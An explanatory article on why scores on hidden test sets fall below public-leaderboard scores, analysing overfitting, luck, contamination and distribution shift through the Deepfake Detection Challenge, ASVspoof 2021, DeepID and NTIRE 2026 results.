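# Public and private holdout sets in detection contests and AI safety evaluations

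## Holdout sets and the reasons a hidden score can be lower

A holdout set is a set of test items that developers keep out of training and use only to score a finished system. A program can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so only its results on other examples show whether it has learned anything general. Many contests and benchmarks have both a public test set, whose scores developers see while they are still working, and a private (or hidden) test set, which is used only for the final evaluation.

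Scores on the hidden set are often lower than scores on the public set. This happens in contests to detect deepfakes, synthetic speech, machine-written text and backdoored models (models with a concealed trigger that changes their behaviour). It matters for safety tests of language models too, because a model that declines nearly every harmful request on a well-known list may decline fewer of the requests that nobody at the company has seen. Overfitting is only one possible cause of a lower hidden score, and different causes call for different remedies.

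### Who holds which data

In ordinary development, one team holds all the data. It fits the system to a training set, whose items come with correct answers, or labels, compares versions on a validation set, and scores the chosen version on a test set, ideally once. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split works only while each set is kept to its own purpose. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026), which includes a plan for a contest in that field, notes that picking the model with the best test score already leaks information from the test set, and that developers rarely follow the rule of using a test set only once.

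*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes the usual arrangement for a contest. The organiser splits the data into a training set, a set for the public leaderboard and a set for final scoring, and gives entrants the labels for the training set only. Entrants make their own validation set from the training data, and the organiser cannot check how they do it.

The organiser needs two test sets because entrants can tune their submissions to any set whose scores they see. A live leaderboard keeps people working and shows them where they stand. But each score also gives them information about the items in the public set, so an entrant who submits two hundred versions and keeps the best will end up with one that scores well partly because it happens to suit those items. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) reports frequent complaints about such inflated public scores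 on the forums of Kaggle, the most widely used contest platform. To avoid this inflation, Kaggle ranks entrants on a private part of the test set.

Kaggle's Higgs boson physics contest, which drew close to 2,000 participants, had a clear case of overfitting to the public leaderboard. The team that led that leaderboard finished eighth. A fall of seven places proves little by itself when the top ten are close together, but *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports better evidence. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results show a sharp peak on the public data that does not appear on the private data.

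### Degrees of hiding

The mildest way to hide a test set is to publish the items and withhold the labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined contests in which Kaggle shuffled public and private items together and released them all unlabelled. Entrants submitted predictions for every item without knowing which items counted towards which score. This method takes little effort and doesn't require entrants to hand over code, but they can study the items, guess labels by hand, or train a system on the unlabelled inputs.

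Organisers can limit access further by releasing the items only for a short period at the end. The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, an early image-recognition contest, distributed its training data first and its unlabelled test images later, with a deadline for predictions. Cioppa and colleagues also discuss a "sealed exam", in which entrants freeze their systems in advance, an independent party runs them all on unseen tasks, and the tasks then become public so that outsiders can audit the scoring. Later models may then train on those tasks.

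In the strictest arrangement, a black-box test, entrants submit code or a model and the organiser runs it without ever releasing the items. The Deepfake Detection Challenge worked this way. Nobody can train on the items as long as they stay private, but outsiders can't verify the scores, and each reported score still reveals a little about the items. Some organisers plan for a leak. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has 672 reserve items to replace its hidden split if it leaks.

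Forecasting contests keep their test answers hidden by scoring models on outcomes that don't yet exist while entrants can still tune their models. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes Kaggle's Optiver contest, where the final phase scored models on closing prices of Nasdaq-listed stocks from after the last submission.

### The measures

Detection contests mostly use the first three measures below and safety tests the last three. The examples are invented.

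| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of items the system labels correctly | 90 of 100 clips right: 90% |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | Probability that a random positive item gets a higher score than a random negative one | A random fake outscores a random genuine clip 8 times in 10: 0.80 |
| Log loss | Average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to the correct answer | Answering 50% every time: 0.69 |
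| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests the model declines | 95 of 100 declined: 95% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests the model wrongly declines | 8 of 100 declined: 8% |
| Attack success rate | Share of adversarial attempts that get a harmful result | 12 of 100 work: 12% |

AUC does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold for calling something fake. Google's *ROC and AUC* describes a spam filter with an AUC of 1.0, which always rates a random spam email above a random legitimate one; whether the filter blocks either email still depends on the threshold. A detector can therefore keep its AUC on new data while its accuracy at a fixed threshold falls sharply. Log loss penalizes confident wrong answers. Giving 99% to the wrong answer produces a loss of 4.6 on that item, nearly seven times the loss from a 50% prediction.

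Refusal and over-refusal rates come from refusal benchmarks, which are sets of prompts used to measure how often a model declines. The same two rates can describe a guardrail model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Attack success rates usually come from red-team sets, which are stored collections of adversarial prompts or scenarios. Smaller numbers are better for log loss, over-refusal and attack success, so "a lower hidden score" here means a worse result, even when the number itself is higher.

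### Four causes

A hidden score can be lower by chance alone, which is the easiest cause to forget. A test set is a sample, and a second sample will give a somewhat different score even if nothing else has changed. The 95% margin of error on an accuracy score is at most about one percentage point either way with 10,000 items, and about four points with 500.

Luck is as likely to raise the hidden score of a single system fixed in advance as to lower it, but a system picked for having the top score is likely to have been lucky, so its score tends to fall on new data. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. One guesser has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 90% right. Among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that somebody does so is 18%, and that person's score will fall back towards 50% on the next 20 tosses,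 even though no one has tuned anything or seen a test item. The effect is smaller on real leaderboards, but large enough to matter. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, and estimate that about 0.9 points of the leaders' 79.2% is luck. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Hiding the test does not remove this bias, because it comes from sampling noise, so a contest winner chosen on private data has a private score that is slightly too high.

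Adaptive overfitting means fitting a system to the chance features of one test set by repeatedly changing the system in response to its scores on that set. People usually suspect it when a hidden score is lower, but its effect seems to be small in ordinary contests. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, some with as many as 35,000 submissions. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger average gaps, and all five had another problem. One had a non-random public/private split, three had a public or private set of roughly 100 to 200 items, and one drew its whole test set from seven people.

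Bönisch and Losaria report an average discrepancy of 5–10% between public and private scores. This looks much worse than the earlier finding but is compatible with it, because the 5–10% is a share of the range of public scores in each contest, counts rises as well as falls, and includes contests, such as Optiver, whose private data came from a later period.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally and without a leaderboard, because a model trained on a large part of the web may have absorbed a published benchmark. *CoEval* (2026) deliberately trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then scored 1.00 on those questions, ahead of the much stronger GPT-4o mini at 0.845. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, GPT-4o mini led by 0.81 to 0.74.

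A hidden score can also be lower because of distribution shift, a difference in kind between the data a system was built or tuned on and the data that test it. This can happen even when people try to prevent it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 pictures, too many for chance to explain the drop. Years of tuning to the old test set probably don't explain it either, because the newest models should then have lost the most, and they generally lost less than older ones. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original ImageNet scores. The most likely cause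 of the drop is a slight difference in how human labellers had filtered the images.

### Separating the causes

Recht and colleagues split a fall in score into an adaptivity gap (how much the old test set inflates the score), a distribution gap (how much the new data differ in kind) and sampling error. They could not measure the first two separately, so they had to argue from how the models ranked. They lacked a second test set that the dataset's creators had split off at random and kept hidden for years.

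With such a set the separation is simple arithmetic. Let A be the score on the public test set. Let B be the score on a same-source holdout, a fresh hidden set made by the same process as the public one. Let C be the score on a shifted holdout, which deliberately contains kinds of item absent from the public set. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

A is the score on the public set, B is the score on a hidden set with the same kind of content, and C is the score on a hidden set with different content. A − B reflects tuning to the public set, exposure to its items, and selection of the entry that was luckiest on it. Neither hidden set was open to tuning or exposure, so B − C reflects the change in content. Chance affects both differences.

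In an invented example, a detector of synthetic speech scores 92% on 2,000 public clips (A), 89% on 2,000 hidden clips from the same voice generators (B), and 74% on 2,000 hidden clips from generators not included in the public set (C). Of the 18-point drop, 3 points are A − B, with a 95% margin for chance of about 1.8 points either way, and 15 are B − C, with a margin of about 2.4. Five-sixths of the drop comes from the new generators, but someone who saw only the 92% and 74% scores might accuse the team of gaming the leaderboard. With 200 clips in each set, the margin on A − B would be nearly 6 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

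The possible causes of A − B can be separated further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each team's first submission, made before it had seen any score, shows no gap on average, while the final submissions average a gap of 2 points. Exposure is then an unlikely explanation, because a model that had trained on the public items would have had its advantage from the start. Tuning is a better explanation. The winner's extra point may come from selection, or the winner may have tuned harder.

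All this depends on B being what it is claimed to be. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) warns that two splits of one benchmark can differ in difficulty, style or construction. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well language models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks, and most models do better on the public half, by up to 9.6 points. Models from the same company tend to have similar gaps, which looks suspicious. But with this many tasks, chance can move one model's gap by about 6 points, and because every model faces the same two halves, a split that happened to make the public half easier would raise all their gaps. *MCP-Atlas* treats the pattern as a reason for an audit and does not allege contamination, which seems right. Gaps of this size are not inevitable. The public and private halves of *GIM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, ranked 47 model configurations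 almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97.

B must also be free of exposure, because a model that has trained on both sets may show no gap between them. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) examined language models on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. One model, whose documentation mentions training on the development split, scored 1.000 on the English part of that split and 0.890 on the English test split. Another scored 0.998 on the development split and 1.000 on the test split, probably because it had trained on both.

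### Why detection and safety tests are harder

Recht and colleagues saw double-digit falls even in a setting they called benign, where nobody was trying to make photographs hard to recognise. But people who produce deepfakes, spam or jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) change their methods, partly because their tools improve and partly because detectors start to catch the old ones.

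B is a fair guide to an ordinary classifier's future performance as long as the world stays roughly as it was, but for a detector it measures performance against older fakes. C is closer to what an operator needs to know, but it depends on which new kinds of item the organiser included, and a good result on three unfamiliar voice generators doesn't guarantee a good result on a fourth. Organisers also tend to collect items that weren't designed to fool the particular system under test. An attacker with access to that system can keep trying variations until one gets through, so even a low C may overstate how well the detector would perform against such an attacker.

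## The Deepfake Detection Challenge and its black-box test

Facebook (now Meta) ran the Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2019–2020 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities. It is probably the best-known contest in which hidden scores were far below public ones. Facebook built the hidden set in two halves and published the winners' scores on each, which allows a more exact account of the drop than the usual one. Most accounts quote 82.56% and 65.18% and treat the difference as a measure of how badly detectors perform on new material.

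### How the contest worked

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook made its own videos so that everyone on film had agreed to take part. The company paid 3,426 actors to talk on camera in ordinary indoor and outdoor settings, then swapped faces between people of similar appearance. Most of the fakes came from an autoencoder, a network with one encoder shared by two faces and a separate decoder for each. The encoder learns what the faces have in common, such as pose and lighting. Sending a frame of one person through the other person's decoder puts the second face on the first person's body.

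Entrants received 119,154 ten-second training clips, of which 100,000 were fakes. Between December 2019 and the end of March 2020, 2,114 teams submitted about 35,000 models. They submitted these as code, which Kaggle ran on a public test set of 4,000 clips showing 214 people who did not appear in the training data. Entrants could see their log loss on the leaderboard but not the clips. *Video Face Manipulation Detection Through Ensemble of CNNs* (2020), a paper by one of the teams, notes that participants knew roughly how many clips the public set had, but not where the clips in either test set came from or which techniques had produced the fakes.

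After the deadline, each team could put forward two submissions, and Facebook ran them on a private set of 10,000 clips. Half came from the same stock of actors' videos as the public set, with 260 new people. The other half was "organic" video from the internet, both genuine and fake. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) mentions makeup tutorials, paintings and other material that Facebook added because detectors might get it wrong, so this half was not a random sample of internet video.

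Both test sets also had distortions that the training clips lacked, such as blur, noise, changed frame rates, and text or shapes moving across the picture. The private set added others, including greyscale and the dog-face and flower-crown filters used on social media.

### The results and a common mistake

Meta AI reported that the best model on the public set scored 82.56% and the best on the black-box set scored 65.18%. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public set, and the next four prize winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

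The 82.56% belongs to the public leader and the 65.18% to Seferbekov, but many later accounts treat the two figures as one model's fall. *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions* (Khan, Artusi and Dai, 2021) and *Improving Deepfake Detection by Mixing Top Solutions of the DFDC* (Trabelsi, Pic and Dugelay) both do this. Both papers also describe the 65% as a score on videos from the internet or "in the wild", although it covers all 10,000 private clips, half of which Facebook had made itself. Seferbekov's own fall was probably not much smaller than the one they report, since a team in fourth place can't have been far behind the leader. The second error matters more, because it hides that the winner did very well on one half of the private set and badly on the other.

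The percentages are probably not accuracies either. Meta AI calls them accuracy, while Facebook AI, on the contest's own site, calls the same two numbers "average precision", and neither label fits the other evidence. Seferbekov's final log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which suggests that somebody converted the log loss into a percentage. The result is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The public figure seems to have the same origin. Khan and colleagues list a log loss of 0.19207 for the contest's "winning model", which converts to 82.5%. That log loss must be the public leader's score, since no final score was close to it.

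Ordinary accuracy was higher. Trabelsi and colleagues re-ran the five winning models on the 5,000 Facebook-made private clips, which the company had released, and Seferbekov's model classified 92.68% of them correctly. If its accuracy on the whole private set had been 65.18%, its accuracy on the internet half would have been below 38%, much worse than chance. Even 50% accuracy on that half would have brought its overall accuracy to 71%. So the statement that nobody reached 70% is probably false if "accuracy" means the share of clips classified correctly. On a different set of 2,000 videos, the same researchers found that the model had a log loss of 0.68, which converts to about 51%, but an accuracy of 75%.

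The order of the winners deserves less attention than it usually gets, because one confident mistake could have decided first prize. Seferbekov beat the second-placed team, WM, by 0.00044 in average log loss, which totals 4.4 over 10,000 clips. Giving 99% probability to the wrong answer on a single clip would add slightly more than that to a team's total.

### Where the fall came from

The table shows log losses, so lower is better, and 0.693 is no better than guessing. The private figures come from Dolhansky and colleagues. Zhao, Cui and Zhou, who made up team WM, report a public loss of 0.287 for their best submission, and The Medics report 0.253 in their write-up, *DFDC*. The other three winners ranked between the public leader (0.192) and The Medics, so their best public scores must lie between 0.192 and 0.253.

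| Team | Public rank | Public set | Private set, Facebook-made half | Private set, internet half | Private set, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.19–0.25 | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM | 37 | 0.287 | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.19–0.25 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen years old | 10 | 0.19–0.25 | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.253 | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

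Seferbekov reported in his notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *A prize winning solution for DFDC challenge*, that one of his single models had a public score of 0.22. His final entry combined several models, which usually helps, so its public score was probably close to 0.2. It scored about the same, 0.198, on the Facebook-made half of the private set, but 0.661 on the internet half. The average of the two halves is almost exactly its overall score.

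The two teams with known public scores did better on the Facebook-made private clips than on the public ones. WM's overall loss rose by 0.142 from the public set to the private set. The internet clips added about 0.197, and the Facebook-made clips subtracted about 0.054. In terms of the earlier A, B and C comparison, the change in content accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance.

Still, Seferbekov did tune to the leaderboard. He chose his rule for combining the predictions from 32 frames (if enough frames look clearly fake, average only those) because it improved a public score from 0.25 to 0.22, and he dropped more complex methods that did worse there. But such choices can be real improvements, and his score on the new Facebook-made clips suggests that most of the gain carried over.

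Lomnitz and Hampel-Arias report a similar decline for IQT Labs, a team well below the top, in *DeepFake Detection Challenge, Pt. II*. Its entry's score worsened from 0.44 on the public test to 0.56 on the private one, yet it fell only one place. Most other entries got worse too. If tuning had been the main cause, we would expect the decline to depend heavily on how much each team had tuned to the leaderboard. But the scores worsened by similar amounts, 0.12 for this middling entry and 0.14 for WM, which looks more like the effect of a harder test.

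The results should be read with some caution. The Facebook-made half was not a perfect same-source holdout. The public set included fakes made with StyleGAN, a face-generating network that Facebook had not used for the training clips, and the private set had none, which may have made the private clips easier. The new filters probably made at least some of them harder. Dolhansky and colleagues found that the flower crown was the hardest overlay for the models, although it covers only a bit of the forehead. The dog filter, which covers the nose and mouth, was among the easier ones. The 5,000 clips also show only 260 people, so they provide less evidence than 5,000 clips of different people would, because a model that misclassifies one clip of a person is likely to misclassify others.

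If the Facebook-made half of the private set was easier, it could have hidden some overfitting. WM improved by 0.108 on it and The Medics by 0.037, while Seferbekov, who had ranked higher in public, seems to have improved by little or nothing. This pattern would appear if the teams at the top of the public board owed part of their position to tuning or luck, but it would also appear without any tuning, because a team in 37th place can become a prize winner only by improving more than its rivals. Even if the Facebook-made clips were easier by the full 0.108, and tuning cancelled all of that benefit for Seferbekov, the effect of tuning would be less than a quarter of the 0.462 gap between his scores on the two private halves.

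When the results came out, the cause was unclear. Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* repeats a guess from *Fortune* magazine that the contest videos differed subtly from genuine deepfakes in ways the models couldn't handle. The split scores support this guess but don't identify which differences mattered. The internet clips differed in many ways at once: other people had filmed them, the fakes had been made with other tools, and Facebook had chosen some of the real clips to be confusing. Outsiders can't separate these factors because Facebook released only the half it had made itself.

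### Two readings of the same scores

Facebook's staff drew two rather different lessons from the contest. In the announcement, Meta AI takes the change in rankings as a sign of how important it is to generalize to unforeseen examples, and calls deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem". The paper by Dolhansky and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the announcement, agrees that the problem is unsolved. But it concludes that a model trained only on the contest's data can generalize to real deepfakes. On the internet clips alone, the best models had an AUC of 0.734 and an average precision of 0.753. (Precision is the share of flagged clips that really are fake, recall is the share of all fakes that the model flags, and average precision summarizes precision over the whole range of recall.)

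Both readings are defensible, because the two kinds of score measure different things. AUC depends only on how the model orders the clips, and 0.734 is clearly better than chance (0.5). Log loss also depends on how confident the model is, and the winners were far too confident on unfamiliar video. NtechLab's 0.704 on the internet clips is worse than the score for answering 50% every time. Moving all its answers towards 50% would have improved that score without changing its AUC. Part of the collapse in log loss is therefore a calibration problem, which an operator with some labelled internet videos could reduce fairly easily, but the weak ordering is harder to fix.

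Dolhansky and colleagues also note that models that did well on Facebook-made clips tended to do well on internet clips. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 40% of the private scores were worse than the score for answering 50% for every clip, and models that fail on everything will produce such a correlation without revealing much about the good ones. Among the five winners, NtechLab was the best on the Facebook-made half and the worst on the internet half. That is also weak evidence, because five teams with nearly equal totals must have roughly opposite strengths on the two halves.

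Later tests suggest that the models transfer, though unevenly. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) tested Seferbekov's model on deepfakes collected from the internet and found a precision of 71% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81%. These figures imply that the model caught about 94% of the fakes, but that nearly three in ten of the videos it flagged were real. When Trabelsi and colleagues tested the five winners on 2,000 other videos, four had accuracies between 71% and 81%. The fifth, Eighteen years old, scored 92%, and the researchers left it out of their later experiments on that set to avoid a possible bias. These results support the claim that the models "can generalize" if that means doing better than chance, but they are a poor basis for relying on one of the models to remove videos.

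### Precision when fakes are rare

Half the clips in each test set were fakes. On a social network the share may be below one in a million, so Dolhansky and colleagues propose a measure called weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

Here TP is the number of fakes the model flags, and FP is the number of genuine videos it flags by mistake. The weight α corrects for the shortage of genuine videos in the test by counting each false alarm there as α false alarms in use. If there are x genuine videos for every fake in ordinary traffic and y for every fake in the test set, then α = x/y.

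Seferbekov's results on the internet clips show how much this matters. Suppose 2,500 of those 5,000 clips were fakes. With a threshold so strict that it caught only a tenth of them, his model had a precision of 0.98, so it would flag 250 fakes and about 5 genuine videos. The paper sets α to 100, so the 5 false alarms count as 500 and the weighted precision is 250/750, or one-third. Two alarms in three would be false. With a threshold loose enough to catch nine-tenths of the fakes, the model's precision was 0.54, which gives a weighted precision of about 1%.

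Weighted precision is also low on the Facebook-made clips, despite the better scores. If the errors of a model with 92.68% accuracy fall equally on fakes and genuine clips, its weighted precision at α = 100 is about 11%, or one correct alarm in nine. An α of 100 also understates how rare fakes are. If they are one in a million, even the strict threshold on internet clips would produce about 20,000 false alarms for every fake caught. A model like this may still help an expert who already suspects a particular video, because fakes are much more common among suspicious videos than among all uploads.

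Weighted precision is a poor way to pick a winner, however. At the strict threshold, the result depends on about five false alarms, and five more would cut it from one-third to one-fifth. Facebook ranked the teams by log loss partly because weighted precision is noisy.

### The disqualified leaders

Seferbekov did not lead the preliminary final standings. Facebook disqualified the winning submissions of the top two teams for using outside data that it said the rules did not allow. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) reports that the first-place team, All Faces Are Real, had trained partly on a public collection of Flickr portraits and on faces taken from YouTube videos whose licence permits commercial use.

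The contest allowed external data if it was free to all participants and the team using it posted it on the contest forum before the deadline. The team All Faces Are Real said it had met these conditions. According to the team, Facebook and Kaggle applied a different rule, on the documentation that winners must supply, and asked the team for permission from the individuals who appeared in the data. The team could not identify them.

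Facebook had reasons to be strict. It had built its own dataset around consent, and videos from the open internet could also overlap with the internet half of the private set, which would give a team an advantage unrelated to better detection. Dolhansky and colleagues write that Facebook set a trap for models overfitted to YouTube data by putting the logos of deepfake YouTube channels on genuine clips only. A model that had learned to link those logos with fakes would get these clips wrong. Dolhansky and colleagues treat this use of YouTube data as forbidden, but the external-data rule that Synced quotes contains no such ban. During the contest, Seferbekov asked how the organisers would check compliance, and his separate question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months.

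A black-box test controls what entrants know about the test items but not what they train on, which depends on written rules. In this contest, the consent requirement that decided the outcome was in the rule about winners' paperwork. It would have been better to put it next to the permission to use outside data, and to check each team's sources before the final scoring. Some teams avoided the problem. For example, the only outside models Zhao and colleagues used were ones that other entrants had already posted in the forum's disclosure thread.

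The disqualified submissions had apparently beaten Seferbekov's on the private set, so the headline result of 65.18% was the best score among eligible entries but somewhat below the best overall. All Faces Are Real is still seventh on the final list, with a log loss of 0.445, presumably for its other submission.

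## Public and hidden scores in later detection contests

In the 2020 deepfake contest, nearly all of the drop came from the internet videos in the private set. Three later contests, covering six tasks in total, published two scores for their leading entries. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports on three tasks in detecting fake or replayed speech. *DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues) covers a 2025 contest on forged identity documents. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) covers a contest on face manipulation in blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded pictures.

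| Task | Measure | Leader on the public set | Leader on the hidden set | New in the hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake speech over phone lines (ASVspoof 2021) | Equal error rate | 0.9% → 1.3%, stayed 1st | Same team | Three more transmission codecs |
| Replayed speech (ASVspoof 2021) | Equal error rate | 24.8% → 29.0%, 1st → 5th | 23.6% → 24.3%, 2nd → 1st | A better replay loudspeaker, some rooms |
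| Compressed fake speech (ASVspoof 2021) | Equal error rate | 0.1% → 23.6%, 1st → 22nd | 0.2% → 15.6%, 2nd → 1st | Two new sources of speech, many more fakes, more compression formats |
| Forged documents, detection (DeepID) | F1 | 0.991 → 0.719, 1st → 3rd | 0.712 → 0.788, 7th → 1st | Real documents in place of invented ones |
| Forged documents, finding the altered area (DeepID) | F1 | 0.784 → 0.716, 1st → 3rd | 0.620 → 0.757, 3rd → 1st | Real documents in place of invented ones |
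| Degraded face manipulations (NTIRE 2026) | AUC | 0.923 → 0.869, 1st → 3rd | 0.922 → 0.917, 2nd → 1st | One more fake method, two more distortions |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, so lower is better. The ranks for the phone and replay tasks follow the organisers' combined cost measure, and the speech and document ranks include the organisers' baseline systems. In the DeepID rows, "public" means a test set that entrants never saw, although they had trained on items of the same kind.

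The public leader kept first place in only one of the six tasks. Drops in score between the public and hidden sets ranged from less than half a percentage point to more than 23 points, but two of the eventual leaders scored higher on the hidden set.

### NTIRE 2026

NTIRE is a yearly set of image-processing contests, and 2026 was the first year with one on robust deepfake detection. It drew 337 participants and 57 final submissions. The organisers took all the pictures from one collection of celebrity face videos and built four sets from them, each slightly broader than the one before:

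- The training set had 1,000 images, half of them fakes made with a single method, FaceSwap. The distortions were ordinary ones such as noise, JPEG compression, smoothing and colour changes. Entrants could add any public dataset.
- The validation set had only 100 images. It added a second fake method and two kinds of noise, both of which entrants could have known from an earlier paper by the organisers.
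- The public test set had 1,000 images. It added a third fake method, FSGAN, and some odder distortions: salt-and-pepper noise, black-and-white filters, and a faint enlarged copy of the picture laid over itself.
- The private test set had another 1,000 images, with one more fake method and two more uncommon distortions.

Entrants could check their progress on the validation set through an online server, which held the labels. The organisers released the public test images 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then collected code and trained models from the top teams and ran them on the private set themselves.

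The NTIRE "public" test score is unusual because entrants could submit repeatedly only against the 100 validation images, so tuning to a leaderboard can't have inflated it. Entrants could still have labelled the 1,000 test images by hand in a day and trained on them. The organisers admit that they could not rule this out, and they used the private set to check for it.

| Team | Public AUC | Private AUC | Fall |
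|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.005 |
| INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.008 |
| AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.054 |
| HCMUS-Aqua | 0.878 | 0.852 | 0.025 |
| acvlab | 0.846 | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| Reagvis Lab | 0.843 | 0.793 | 0.050 |
| Hit Virlab | 0.842 | 0.762 | 0.080 |

With 500 real and 500 fake images in each set, chance can move the gap between a team's public and hidden scores by about 0.03 near the top of this table and 0.04 near the bottom. The falls of ShallowReal, INTSIG and HCMUS-Aqua are within that margin, while the other four teams fell by more. AntInternational led ShallowReal by only 0.0016 on the public set, so that lead was entirely or almost entirely luck.

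Hopf and colleagues saw no major shifts in ranking and so do not suspect that anyone fine-tuned on the test images. They are probably right, but a stable ranking is weak evidence. If several teams had trained on the public images, their scores would all have dropped on the private set and the ranking might have stayed the same. The one shift, in which the public leader fell below two rivals, is also what we would expect if that team had fitted its model to the public images.

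The design and the teams' methods provide better evidence. Seventh-placed Hit Virlab fell the furthest, but a team that had secretly trained on the test images should have placed higher on the public set. AntInternational's fall also has an innocent explanation. The team trained its model on artificially degraded pictures, using distortions that included greyscale conversion and salt-and-pepper noise, two of the odder ones in the public test set. A team that guessed those correctly but missed the two extra distortions in the private set would show this pattern. That explanation can't fully account for which teams fell, because HCMUS-Aqua trained with 18 kinds of distortion and images from 14 datasets and still seems to have lost a little.

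In the A, B and C terms used earlier, the contest has an A and a C but no B. The organisers could have produced a B without new pictures by separately scoring the private images that use only the public set's fake methods and distortions. If a team had trained on the public images, its score would drop on this part as well as on the rest of the private set, while a team with an honest gap in its training would score lower only on the rest.

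### The DeepID contest

The Idiap Research Institute and the identity-verification company PXL Vision ran the DeepID contest with two different test sets. Real identity documents are private, so the organisers gave entrants FantasyID, a collection of invented cards with real faces from public datasets and made-up personal details. They printed the cards, then photographed or scanned them. They made the forgeries by swapping the portrait or rewriting text such as a name or date. One test set came from FantasyID, with some new card designs and attacks. The other consisted of 20,000 images of real documents from PXL Vision and forged versions of them. Entrants submitted packaged programs, which the organisers ran on a server with no network access. The final score weighted the FantasyID test at 0.3 and the real-document test at 0.7.

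Of the 26 teams, six beat the baseline on detection. The Sunlight team from Sun Yat-sen University won with F1 scores of 0.991 on FantasyID and 0.719 on the real documents. UAM-Biometrics, from Madrid, had the best score on the real documents, 0.788, but its 0.712 on FantasyID was below the unmodified baseline's 0.807. The winner therefore depended on how the two scores were weighted. The company Incode would have come first if FantasyID had counted for between about 18% and 22%, and UAM-Biometrics would have if it had counted for less than about 18%.

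Nobody had seen either test set, so tuning to a leaderboard or exposure to test items probably doesn't explain Sunlight's fall of 0.272. The fall is much closer to a pure effect of content (B − C). The baseline, TruFor, is a general detector of image forgeries that the organisers supplied ready-made, with no special training on the invented cards. It fell by 0.145 between the same two sets, about half as much as Sunlight. The rest of Sunlight's fall suggests that it had learned things about FantasyID that don't carry over to real documents. This division is rough because F1 also depends on the share of forgeries in a set.

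Sunlight noticed that the genuine pictures in the contest data had a JPEG quality of 95 and the forged ones 75, so a detector could do well by recognising the compression alone. Sunlight recompressed its training pictures at random qualities, which should have weakened this shortcut, so it is unclear how much of the fall it explains. UAM-Biometrics trained TruFor further on the invented cards, with a penalty that kept the new model's internal features close to the original's. This seems to have lowered its score on the invented cards and raised it on the real ones.

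In the task of marking the altered area, three of the five listed systems, including the baseline, scored higher on the hidden pictures of real documents than on the public FantasyID pictures, although the hidden pictures were harder in the other task.

### Speech

ASVspoof is a long-running series of contests in detecting spoofed speech, meaning synthetic voices, converted voices and recordings played back to fool a voice-recognition system. The 2021 edition is the most informative case here because the organisers published the public and hidden scores for every entry, then analysed the largest gap between them.

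Entrants trained on data from the 2019 edition. During the contest they could submit a limited number of times against a "progress" set, and the final ranking used a larger evaluation set. They had the audio for both sets but not the labels.

On the compressed-speech task, the best error rate on the progress set fell from 11.6% to 0.10% during the contest. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), the organisers' first report, calls this progress illusory because the best error rate in the final evaluation was 15.6%. The 0.10% and 15.6% belong to different teams, as do the two well-known figures from the 2020 video contest. Later tables show that the entry with 0.10% ended at 23.57%, almost the same as one of the organisers' baselines, which had scored 11.61% on the progress set and ended at 23.48%.

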